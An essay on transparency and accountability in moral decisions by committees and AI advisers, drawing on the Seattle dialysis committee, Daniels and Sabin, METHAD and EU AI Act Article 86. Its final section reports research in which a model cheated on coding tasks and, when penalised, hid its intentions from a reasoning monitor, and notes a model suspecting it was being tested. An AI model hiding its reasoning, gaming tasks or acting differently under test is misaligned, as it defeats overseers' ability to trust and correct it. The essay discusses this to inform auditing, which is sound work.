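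Bernard Williams called such views "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He objected to a society in which a few people know the real justification for its moral rules and manage everyone else's beliefs. His criticism applies even without a ruling class. A defender can answer that Sidgwick's reasoning doesn't require one, since any doctor might face such a choice, but within the hospital the doctor still knows why she broke the promise, and the patient must continue to believe in a rule the doctor has abandoned.

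Secret exceptions can also fail by the utilitarian standard that Sidgwick's followers use to justify them. Suppose each exception saves one life but has a 5% chance of coming out, and a scandal would lead to 30 deaths because people would stop donating organs. The expected loss is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 lives, more than the exception saves. If a hospital made fifty such exceptions, the chance that all of them would stay secret is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. These figures are invented, and a low enough risk of exposure would reverse the result. But they show why esoteric morality is more plausible for a rare act by one person than for a committee or computer system that decides case after case. A person who keeps an exception secret also loses the critics who might have told her that she had misjudged it.

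### Private choices

Society is not entitled to examine the daughter's decision about the care home. Lazar makes an exception for choices over which a person is rightly sovereign, such as some gifts and deeply personal decisions about relationships. People do not have to explain these choices to outsiders. As long as the father understands his situation, he has the final say about where he lives, and neither he nor his daughter has to justify the decision to the neighbours.

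The argument from error has no such limit. The neighbours might well notice something the family has missed. But Mill also feared the pressure of public opinion on how individuals live. A family that had to defend every decision would have little freedom left, and correcting a few mistakes wouldn't make up for that. The daughter can ask for outside criticism when she wants it, as she did with her friend.

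A person may still have to give reasons for a private choice. If the daughter decides to stop visiting unless her father moves, he can fairly ask why, because she is putting pressure on him about his own home. Her brother may also be entitled to an explanation if she expects him to help pay. These claims to an explanation are based on respect and the father's need to plan, and they belong to members of the family.

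Society gains a limited interest in the case if the father can no longer decide for himself, because the law then gives someone else power over him when he can't object effectively. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires anyone who decides for him to act in his best interests, and a court can review the decision.

### One adviser, millions of private conversations

The daughter's conversation with a chatbot is private, but the same company's chatbot may be having millions of similar conversations. The argument for treating its advice as a public matter is that a company has power over people if it can shape their attitudes and they can't do the same in return. Many small effects can add up to a great deal of power, so when a company's chatbot gives moral advice to millions, the public should be able to find out how it advises people.

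The first premise follows Lazar, who argues that even modest influence over each individual can amount to significant power when few enough people hold that influence. Suppose a million people a year ask the same chatbot about moving a parent into care, and an update makes 2% of them choose a care home when they would otherwise have arranged help at home. That would put 20,000 more parents into care homes each year. Their families would have no way of noticing a pattern, and most of the parents would never have agreed to consult the chatbot.

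One objection is that users choose to ask for advice and may ignore it, so the company influences them without controlling them. Popular novelists and preachers also change people's values, and few people think they owe the public an explanation. Another objection is that officials who examine moral advice might start to dictate it. A government that could order chatbots to discourage divorce or praise military service would have a worse kind of power than the company it was meant to restrain.

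Lazar's own distinctions make the argument harder to complete. He distinguishes power exercised in the community's name, power exercised on its behalf, and power the community merely permits. A company that sells a chatbot ordinarily exercises the last kind. He thinks such a company must still be able to show that it has permission, but that the full procedural standards may not apply. The argument is much stronger if a hospital adopts the chatbot to rank patients, because the advice then helps the hospital exercise public power.

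The argument from error supports more openness than this. Anyone can read a preacher's published sermons or a newspaper's advice column and notice a bias, but only the company can see how its chatbot answers a million private questions. Outsiders therefore have good reason to ask the company for the chatbot's instructions, the results of tests on invented cases, and notice of important changes. None of this requires anyone to read the daughter's messages, and critics could publish their findings without power to approve or forbid particular advice.

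### Accepting a verdict one disagrees with

Openness won't make people agree. After the committee publishes its reasons, some patients may still think that age should count for more, or for nothing. They need another reason to accept the result.

In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov (2025) distinguish two kinds of reason to accept a verdict. A person has an epistemic reason if theverdict's source is likely to be right, and a political reason if the verdict comes from a process they should respect even when they lose, such as a fair election. Schuster and Kilov argue that three common ways of giving values to AI systems provide neither kind of reason to accept the systems' verdicts on morally controversial questions.

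One method is crowdsourcing, in which developers collect many people's moral judgements and train a system to match them. But a majority can be wrong, and an online survey doesn't have the authority of an election. Another method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. The raters usually follow a company's instructions, and the public hasn't chosen them to settle moral disputes. A third method is constitutional AI, in which a developer writes down principles and uses a model to judge answers against them. Publishing the principles at least lets people criticise them, but it doesn't show that they are correct or that the company had the right to choose them for everybody.

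Wider participation could help with the political problem. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. This drew on a broader range of views than a company's staff could. But other Americans had not chosen the participants to represent them, and people in other countries had no say.

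The criticism matters more for the hospital than for the daughter because the committee's decision binds the patients, so they need a political reason to accept it. The daughter doesn't need one to accept advice she is free to reject, just as she doesn't need to have elected her priest to accept his. The patients' reason would have to come from the committee's own authority and procedures, along with arguments its members were themselves prepared to defend. Adopting a system trained by one of these methods wouldn't provide it.

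### When the judge is unsure

Even one person deciding alone may not know what is right, including when all the facts are clear. Cox (2026), in the law article *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls this normative uncertainty. She thinks it weakens both sides of the debate over whether machines should replace human judges.

Opponents of machine judges say that courts owe people faithful explanations, and that machines can't provide them. Cox replies that conscientious human judges often can't either. In her example, a woman takes control of a driverless car to save a crowd and steers it into a cyclist, who sues her. The judge finds two theories of his duty equally plausible. One requires him to rule for the cyclist and the other for the woman, and under each theory the opposite ruling is obviously wrong.

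The judge can reasonably toss a coin to choose between the two theories, but he can't reasonably say so in his opinion, because both theories agree that a coin toss is no basis for the ruling. So he gives only the winning theory's reasons. Cox argues that a similar problem arises in less extreme cases, since a judge who has weighed several theories will often defeat his own purpose by saying so. She leaves open whether this is a fault in judges, but argues that a demand for faithful explanations doesn't favour them over machines.

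Her judge also fails Kant's test, since he can't announce how he decided without undermining the decision. That is a reason to be uneasy about him as well as more forgiving of machines. A theory of judging that put enough weight on candour would count his misleading opinion as a serious wrong in itself. The example also damages the argument from power less than it damages the demand for a complete account of the judge's reasoning, because the public can still check his authority, the evidence and the quality of the published argument, even though it can't discover the coin toss.

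Supporters of machine judges say that people are entitled only to the better decision, whoever or whatever makes it. Cox answers that this promise means little when nobody is sure what "better" is. Designers usually have to choose an objective in advance, and choosing the most plausible theory can be a mistake. Suppose they are 90% confident in a theory that favours the defendant but treats a ruling for the plaintiff as a minor mistake. They give the other 10% to a theory on which ruling for the defendant would be a disaster. If a minor mistake counts as 1 and a disaster as 100, the expected costs are:

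- ruling for the plaintiff: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- ruling for the defendant: 0.1 × 100 = 10

A machine that follows only the more likely theory would rule for the defendant, although this ruling has a much greater expected harm. Programming the machine to compare expected harms wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the numbers here are invented and rival moral theories may share no scale for comparing mistakes. The criticism applies less neatly to language models because they don't follow a single written theory. Cox accepts that systems trained to predict human decisions might learn some of people's caution, but doubts that they would do so in a principled way.

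She suggests asking how much to decide at once. Driverless cars need general rules because there is no time to deliberate before a crash. Courts exist partly to confront hard cases, so they have more reason to leave some questions open until a case arrives. The hospital committee needs some general rules and some room to decide case by case. A published rule lets patients see in advance how the committee will treat them, but something about a particular patient may make the committee doubt the rule. Cox sees a possible role for machines that remain uncertain about what people want, proceed cautiously and ask questions. Such a system could ask the committee why waiting time should matter for this patient, and leave its members to answer.

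## What would a thorough examination of a moral decision involve?

### The Seattle committee

The Seattle committee that chose dialysis patients in the early 1960s faced much the same choice as the hospital with five patients. Belding Scribner, a Seattle doctor, had invented a tube that could stay in a patient's arm, which let a machine clean the blood of someone with failed kidneys every week for years. Until then, permanent kidney failure had always been fatal. When Seattle's dialysis centre opened in January 1962, it had three machines and room for about nine patients, according to Sanford's *What Scribner Wrought*.

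Doctors ruled out anyone with other serious illnesses, but suitable patients still outnumbered places. The county medical society therefore appointed seven volunteers to choose among them: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. Alexander (1962) described their work in *Life* magazine. On the doctors' advice, the volunteers excluded children and anyone over 45. They also excluded people from outside Washington State, because the state's taxpayers had helped fund the research. These rules left about four candidates for each place. The volunteers agreed to consider each candidate's age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, wealth, emotional stability, education, and past and future work.

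Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. The committee had two places for five candidates: a housewife, a chemist, an accountant, an aircraft worker with six children and a small businessman with three. The housewife's husband couldn't afford to move the family to Seattle. The chemist and the accountant were the best educated, but their families had savings, and one member complained that the committee was about to penalise people for being careful. The surgeon took the businessman's church work as a sign of character. The labour leader thought a widow with three children would remarry more easily than one with six. "How can we possibly be sure of that?" the surgeon asked. After an hour and a half, they chose the businessman and the aircraft worker.

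The committee met in secret, and the public didn't know who its members were. The members chose not to learn the patients' names. All their information about a patient came from that patient's own doctor, who had an obvious reason to make the patient look good, and Alexander pointed out that some doctors write better than others. Sanford reports that the centre also expected patients to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years, and that one war veteran withdrew because he didn't want his neighbours' charity.

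After the *Life* article appeared, critics accused the committee of rewarding middle-class respectability. Two of them, David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier, wrote in a 1967 law review article that "the Pacific Northwest is no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys." Later scrutiny showed that middle-aged, middle-class white men had the best chance of selection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Questions of Life and Death*. John Darrah, the minister on the committee, told the newspaper that the members had never been aware of this bias but that, given who they were, they would of course tend that way.

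Publicity also led Seattle residents to pay for more machines, and by 1971 the centre could treat every suitable patient. In 1972, Congress extended Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, to most people with permanent kidney failure. Publicity therefore ended the need to choose between patients without showing anyone how to choose well. Sanders and Dukeminier admitted that they didn't know the best method, but they thought any of the alternatives they had considered would be better than comparing candidates' worth to society case by case.

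### Four conditions for a fair process

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed an influential account of how to make such decisions, called accountability for reasonableness. In *Accountability for reasonableness*, Daniels (2000) argues that although reasonable people disagree about principles, such as how much priority the sickest patients should have, they can still agree on a fair process. Similarly, *From General Principles to Procedural Values* points out that someone can accept a "not guilty" verdict as legitimate because the trial was fair, and still believe that the defendant did it.

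Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, set four conditions:

- **Publicity:** decision-makers publish the grounds for their decisions.
- **Relevance:** they rely on reasons that the people involved can agree are relevant.
- **Revision and appeal:** they reconsider decisions when people bring new evidence or arguments.
- **Enforcement:** somebody makes sure that they meet the other three conditions.

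The Seattle committee met none of these reliably. The closest it came to an appeal was in 1963, when an Asian-American man it had rejected as over the age limit came to a meeting with his lawyer. Darrah told the Los Angeles Times that the members were so shaken they bent the rules and accepted him. This helped one man who had a lawyer and knew where to go, but not the others over the limit.

*Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees* examined an Israeli committee that helps decide which treatments the public system covers. It found that the committee had stable public support, partly because it was transparent, although no statute required it to publish its decisions or reasons. Without an enforceable requirement, the public has little protection if such a committee becomes secretive.

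Critics also object to the conditions themselves. In *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism*, Badano (2017) argues that the relevance condition excludes too little. For example, it allows decision-makers to give great weight to cost-effectiveness, which adds up health benefits across everyone. Suppose a hospital can either give one patient ten more years of healthy life or, for the same money, give 120 patients a benefit worth a tenth of a year each. Cost-effectiveness favors the second option because it adds up to 12 years, even though each of the 120 patients has far less to lose than the one patient.

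Badano also points out that a committee with a long list of relevant reasons still doesn't know how to weigh them. Its members then have to rely on intuitions they can't fully explain, so habit or lobbying can influence the result unnoticed. Rid (2009), in *Justice and procedure*, finds it unclear what standard of fairness the process satisfies and concludes that its conditions need to be more specific. Daniels and Sabin do accept some limits on what a process can justify, since they say decisions must not be discriminatory.

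These criticisms suggest that an examination should test the decision itself as well as the way people made it.

### Checking the hospital's facts and reasons

Suppose the hospital's files contain the following invented figures, and the AI system ranks the patients A, C, B, D, E.

| Patient | Years of life the treatment would add | Months waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 14 |
| C | 10 | 5 |
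| D | 7 | 11 |
| E | 3 | 8 |

The committee begins by recording the question it asked, the facts it supplied and the advice it received. For an AI system, this includes the exact wording, the version and the full output. Each member should also write down a ranking before seeing the system's, because people are poor judges of whether advice has influenced them. A computer can save all of this automatically, whereas a senior consultant's remark in the corridor may go unrecorded. But the record can't show why the system produced its ranking.

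Next, the committee checks the facts, partly by letting all the patients see their own files. Patient D notices that his forecast is based on an infection that has since cleared up. With the correct information, the system predicts he would gain 11 years instead of 7, which moves him from fourth place to second. The system can redo the forecast in seconds, but its data didn't show that the infection was gone. The hospital should also compare past forecasts with what happened to those patients. If the forecasts are typically off by two years, the one-year difference between C and D is weak evidence that D would gain more.

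The committee then writes its reasoning as premises and a conclusion:

1. The treatment should go to the two patients who would gain the most years.
2. A and D would gain the most years.
3. Therefore, A and D should receive the treatment.

Medical evidence can support the second premise, but the first is a moral claim that somebody has to defend. The system can write a defence of it, although the reasons it gives may not be what produced the ranking. The committee can still use the defence if its members find it convincing and are prepared to take responsibility for it.

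Patient B could object that she has waited for 14 months and A for only two. To see how much this matters, the committee can count each month of waiting as worth *w* extra years of life:

score = years added + *w* × months waiting

B's score is 9 + 14*w* and A's is 12 + 2*w*, so B overtakes A when *w* is more than 0.25. D is in the top two whatever the value of *w*, so the members only have to decide between A and B. That depends on whether a month of waiting should count for more than three extra months of life.

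A formula this simple leaves out a lot, and the members may want to add other considerations, but it lets them see exactly what they disagree about. The Seattle committee never separated its disagreements this way, so nobody could say how many children outweighed a university degree.

### Changing details of the case

To test for consistency, the hospital changes details that shouldn't matter, such as names, postcodes and the order of the files, and checks whether the system still picks the same two patients. Suppose the hospital tries 300 altered versions and the system picks the same two every time. If such changes altered the choice 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no different choice in 300 versions would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the hospital can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, provided the versions it tried are typical.

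The test can detect a feature's influence only if someone thinks to change that feature. A feature that seems relevant can also hide an irrelevant one. In Seattle, a patient's ability to attend treatment was clearly relevant, but the housewife's ability to attend depended on her husband's money.

The hospital then changes details that should matter. It can increase B's waiting time one month at a time until the system ranks her above A. If this happens at 32 months, the system behaves as if 9 + 32*w* = 12 + 2*w*, so *w* is 0.1. It treats a month of waiting as worth about five extra weeks of life. A committee that thinks a month of waiting should count for more than three months of life has a clear reason to reject the system's preference for A.

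The committee has learned this without knowing how the system works internally. But the calculation assumes that the system weighs the two factors consistently, and a language model may not. The hospital should therefore repeat the test with other pairs of patients. If *w* comes out as 0.1 for one pair and 0.6 for another, the system isn't following this rule, and the committee shouldn't describe its ranking as if it were.

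### Hearing people and allowing appeals

The committee also needs to hear from the patients. B might explain that her official waiting time began when a specialist saw her, a year after she first asked her own doctor for help. She might also object to ranking people by the years they would gain, since this favours the young. An AI system can predict such objections, but only B can say whether she accepts the answer to them.

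Meeting a patient can make a committee less fair. The housewife on the Seattle committee wished the members could see the candidates, because she found it hard to judge anyone from a sheet of paper. But when the members did meet one, they broke their own rule for him. It would be fairer to hear all five patients in the same way, with someone to help those who find it hard to speak for themselves. The hospital could also put members of the public on the committee. Daniels mentions a study of two committees on new medical technologies, in which the cardiac committee's single lay member was less effective than the cancer committee's three.

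If members disagree, the committee should record the vote and the minority's reasons. The chairman in Seattle never called a vote until he was sure that everyone agreed. This may have spared the members some distress, but a unanimous vote doesn't show how close the decision was. The hospital's minutes might record that three members preferred A, and that two preferred B because they gave more weight to waiting time. If the AI system gives different rankings when asked repeatedly, the minutes should include that too.

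Finally, patients need a chance to appeal before anyone receives the treatment, since the hospital can't take it back afterwards. Someone who didn't take part in the original decision should hear the appeal. An AI system can quickly redo its ranking with corrected facts, but an appeal may also challenge the rule behind the ranking. If B persuades the hospital to give more weight to waiting time, it should do the same for the next patient in her position. By the same standard, the Seattle committee should have reconsidered everyone it had rejected for being over 45.

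After all this, the members may agree on every fact and still disagree about how much a month of waiting should count. No further test can determine the right weight. They can vote, or draw lots between A and B, and publish what they did. Badano's concern about intuition still applies, but habit or pressure is less likely to determine the decision unnoticed when critics can see the weight the committee used and check whether it uses the same weight next time.

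### An attempt to build an ethics adviser for hospitals

In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) built METHAD, an adviser whose weights people can inspect. It draws on Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's well-known principles: do good, avoid harm, respect the patient's autonomy, and be just. Users enter facts such as the patient's age, the treatment's likely benefits and risks, and whether the patient can make decisions. METHAD then rates the treatment from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

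METHAD isn't a language model. It uses a fuzzy cognitive map, which is a network of factors joined by weighted links. Each factor has a value, and a positive or negative weight determines how much it raises or lowers the next one. A much simplified version with two factors would be:

recommendation = f(0.6 × benefit − 0.7 × refusal), where f(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function f turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose a treatment scores 0.8 for its likely benefit, and the patient's refusal scores 0.9 because he is almost certain he doesn't want it. The sum is 0.48 − 0.63 = −0.15, which f turns into a recommendation of about 0.46, slightly against treatment. If the weight on refusal were 0.4 instead of 0.7, the recommendation would be 0.53, slightly in favour. These weights are invented. The real map has many more factors, and the researchers used machine learning to set its weights.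 According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, they trained it on 69 cases from the medical ethics literature.

*How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* (Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu, 2022) suggests that a program like METHAD could make human committees more transparent, even when they reject its advice. A committee that sees how much weight METHAD gave the patient's refusal can explain why the committee would give it more or less.

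They doubt that METHAD could make better decisions than a committee, because it learned from committees' verdicts. A program that looks for lung cancer can outperform radiologists because it also learns from cancers they missed that later tests revealed, but no later test can show that an ethics committee was wrong. The training cases were also fairly easy, and what a program learns from them may not apply to hard ones, such as whether to put a child through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life. They suggest training a program on large numbers of ordinary people's judgments about simpler cases, though this would still make human opinion the standard.

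METHAD also misses details of particular cases and the stories that patients and families tell, according to *Bioethics Artificial Intelligence Advisory (BAIA)*, a report on a rival system. METHAD models only three of the four principles, leaving out justice, so it can advise on whether one patient should have a treatment, but not on which two of five patients should get it. *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026) found that METHAD and ChatGPT make different kinds of mistakes, and concluded that an ideal adviser would combine features of both.

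Nobody yet knows whether such tools would help patients. METHAD is a proof of concept, and the systematic review *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* found 44 publications on the subject, only one of which reported empirical research.

### Examining an adviser that millions of people use

The hospital can test its AI system on its own cases, but the daughter can't run 300 versions of her father's story through a chatbot before the end of the month, so she depends on what the company publishes and what outsiders discover.

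In *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) argue that information makes something transparent only for a particular audience and purpose. The daughter might need a single page about the chatbot's known faults, while a researcher needs to run thousands of tests. Hayes and colleagues also distinguish three causes of opacity: companies keep secrets, most people lack technical knowledge, and some systems are too complex even for experts. Publishing more information mainly helps with secrecy.

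Some companies publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. Both companies say that their models should not flatter users and should respect their right to make their own decisions. If a chatbot tells the daughter's brother that he is right about everything, she can point out that it is breaking its developer's stated policy. Critics can also object to the policy itself. But the documents don't show how the models actually behave. They also leave much to the model's judgement, so the daughter couldn't use them to predict how a chatbot would weigh her father's safety against his wishes.

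The public has had some influence on such documents. In the 2023 exercise by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, Americans chose principles that overlapped with Anthropic's own by only about half. In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from several countries how its models should behave, and changed parts of the Model Spec in response. These exercises can reveal where a company's values differ from other people's. They are less useful on divisive questions; Anthropic's, for example, left out statements that split the participants. The companies also decided what to do with the results.

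Outside evaluations show what models do, at least on written cases. But 66 of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed used fixed sets of questions, which newer models may have seen in training. Only ten papers checked whether verdicts fell within a reasonable range, and only 13 tested whether a model could adapt to different moral outlooks, which matters if the daughter wants help thinking through her priest's view as well as her own. Test results can also go out of date when a company updates its model.

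Records of real conversations are the best evidence of what advice people receive. Companies hold nearly all of them, so Cheng and colleagues had to ask 52 people to donate their chat histories. But even complete records wouldn't show what happened next. If a chatbot advised a thousand families to choose a care home for a parent, the company might never learn how many did, or how the parents felt about it.

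### What EU law requires

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations base on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

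On paper, this right seems to apply already, but people may not be able to rely on it before December 2027. Article 86 had no separate start date, so the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 applied to it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for the kinds of system that Article 86 covers. The article is not in the part of the Act that contains those duties, but it depends on the postponed rules to determine which systems are high-risk.

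The right could help patients at a European hospital. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services and prioritising emergency patients. But Article 86 doesn't cover a system that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device, so the patients' rights may depend on how the law classifies the program. If the article applies, patient D could learn that the committee relied on a forecast of seven years. The article wouldn't let him inspect the model or, by itself, give him an appeal.

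Private moral advice falls outside Article 86. When the daughter asks a chatbot about the care home, no organisation makes a decision about her. Her father, who might have to move, has no claim either, because only deployers owe these explanations. The Act doesn't treat people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers.

### Cost, privacy and reasons that only pass inspection

A full examination takes time that hospitals could spend on patients, so they could examine only a random sample of decisions in full. If a fault affects 5% of a hospital's decisions, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected decision, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05. The reviewers would still have to recognise the fault. Sampling can reveal a pattern, but it doesn't help a patient whose case isn't in the sample, so every patient still needs a quick way to correct their file and appeal.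 For small private choices, a few minutes' thought is usually enough.

Privacy is a more serious problem for chatbots, because people tell them things they wouldn't tell their families. But outsiders can still learn a lot from invented conversations and from real ones that users volunteer. Companies can also publish summaries. In 2024, Anthropic described a tool called Clio, which uses a model to summarise conversations and group similar ones, and leaves out groups that are too small. Leaving out small groups protects people with unusual problems, but it could also hide bad advice that only a few people receive. Hospitals face the same conflict between privacy and openness. In a small town, neighbours might recognise a patient from the published reasons even without a name, so the hospital may have to give the full reasons only to the patient and publish just the general rule.

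The hardest problem is that advisers may learn to give reasons that pass inspection without changing how they reach their verdicts. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often revealed this in its written reasoning. When they penalised it for such reasoning, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. A developer who rewards a model for moral explanations that satisfy inspectors might get a similar result.

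People also adapt to inspection. A committee can learn to write minutes that nobody could object to, and candidates can learn what it wants. Alexander observed that under Seattle's criteria, a man would improve his chances by having many children, getting rid of his money, and falling ill when few others had the same disease.

Inspectors can detect misleading explanations more easily if they test verdicts too. If a system's explanation is that it ignores postcodes, but its ranking changes when only the postcode changes, inspectors can see that the explanation is wrong, however well written it is. Inspectors should keep some test cases secret and replace them regularly, and developers shouldn't train models on the inspectors' results. Secrecy conflicts a little with publicity, but inspectors can publish their methods immediately and the test cases after retiring them. Secret cases may not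 be enough if a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it suspected it was being tested. Inspectors therefore also need to compare test results with the advice the model gives in ordinary conversations, which requires some access to usage data.
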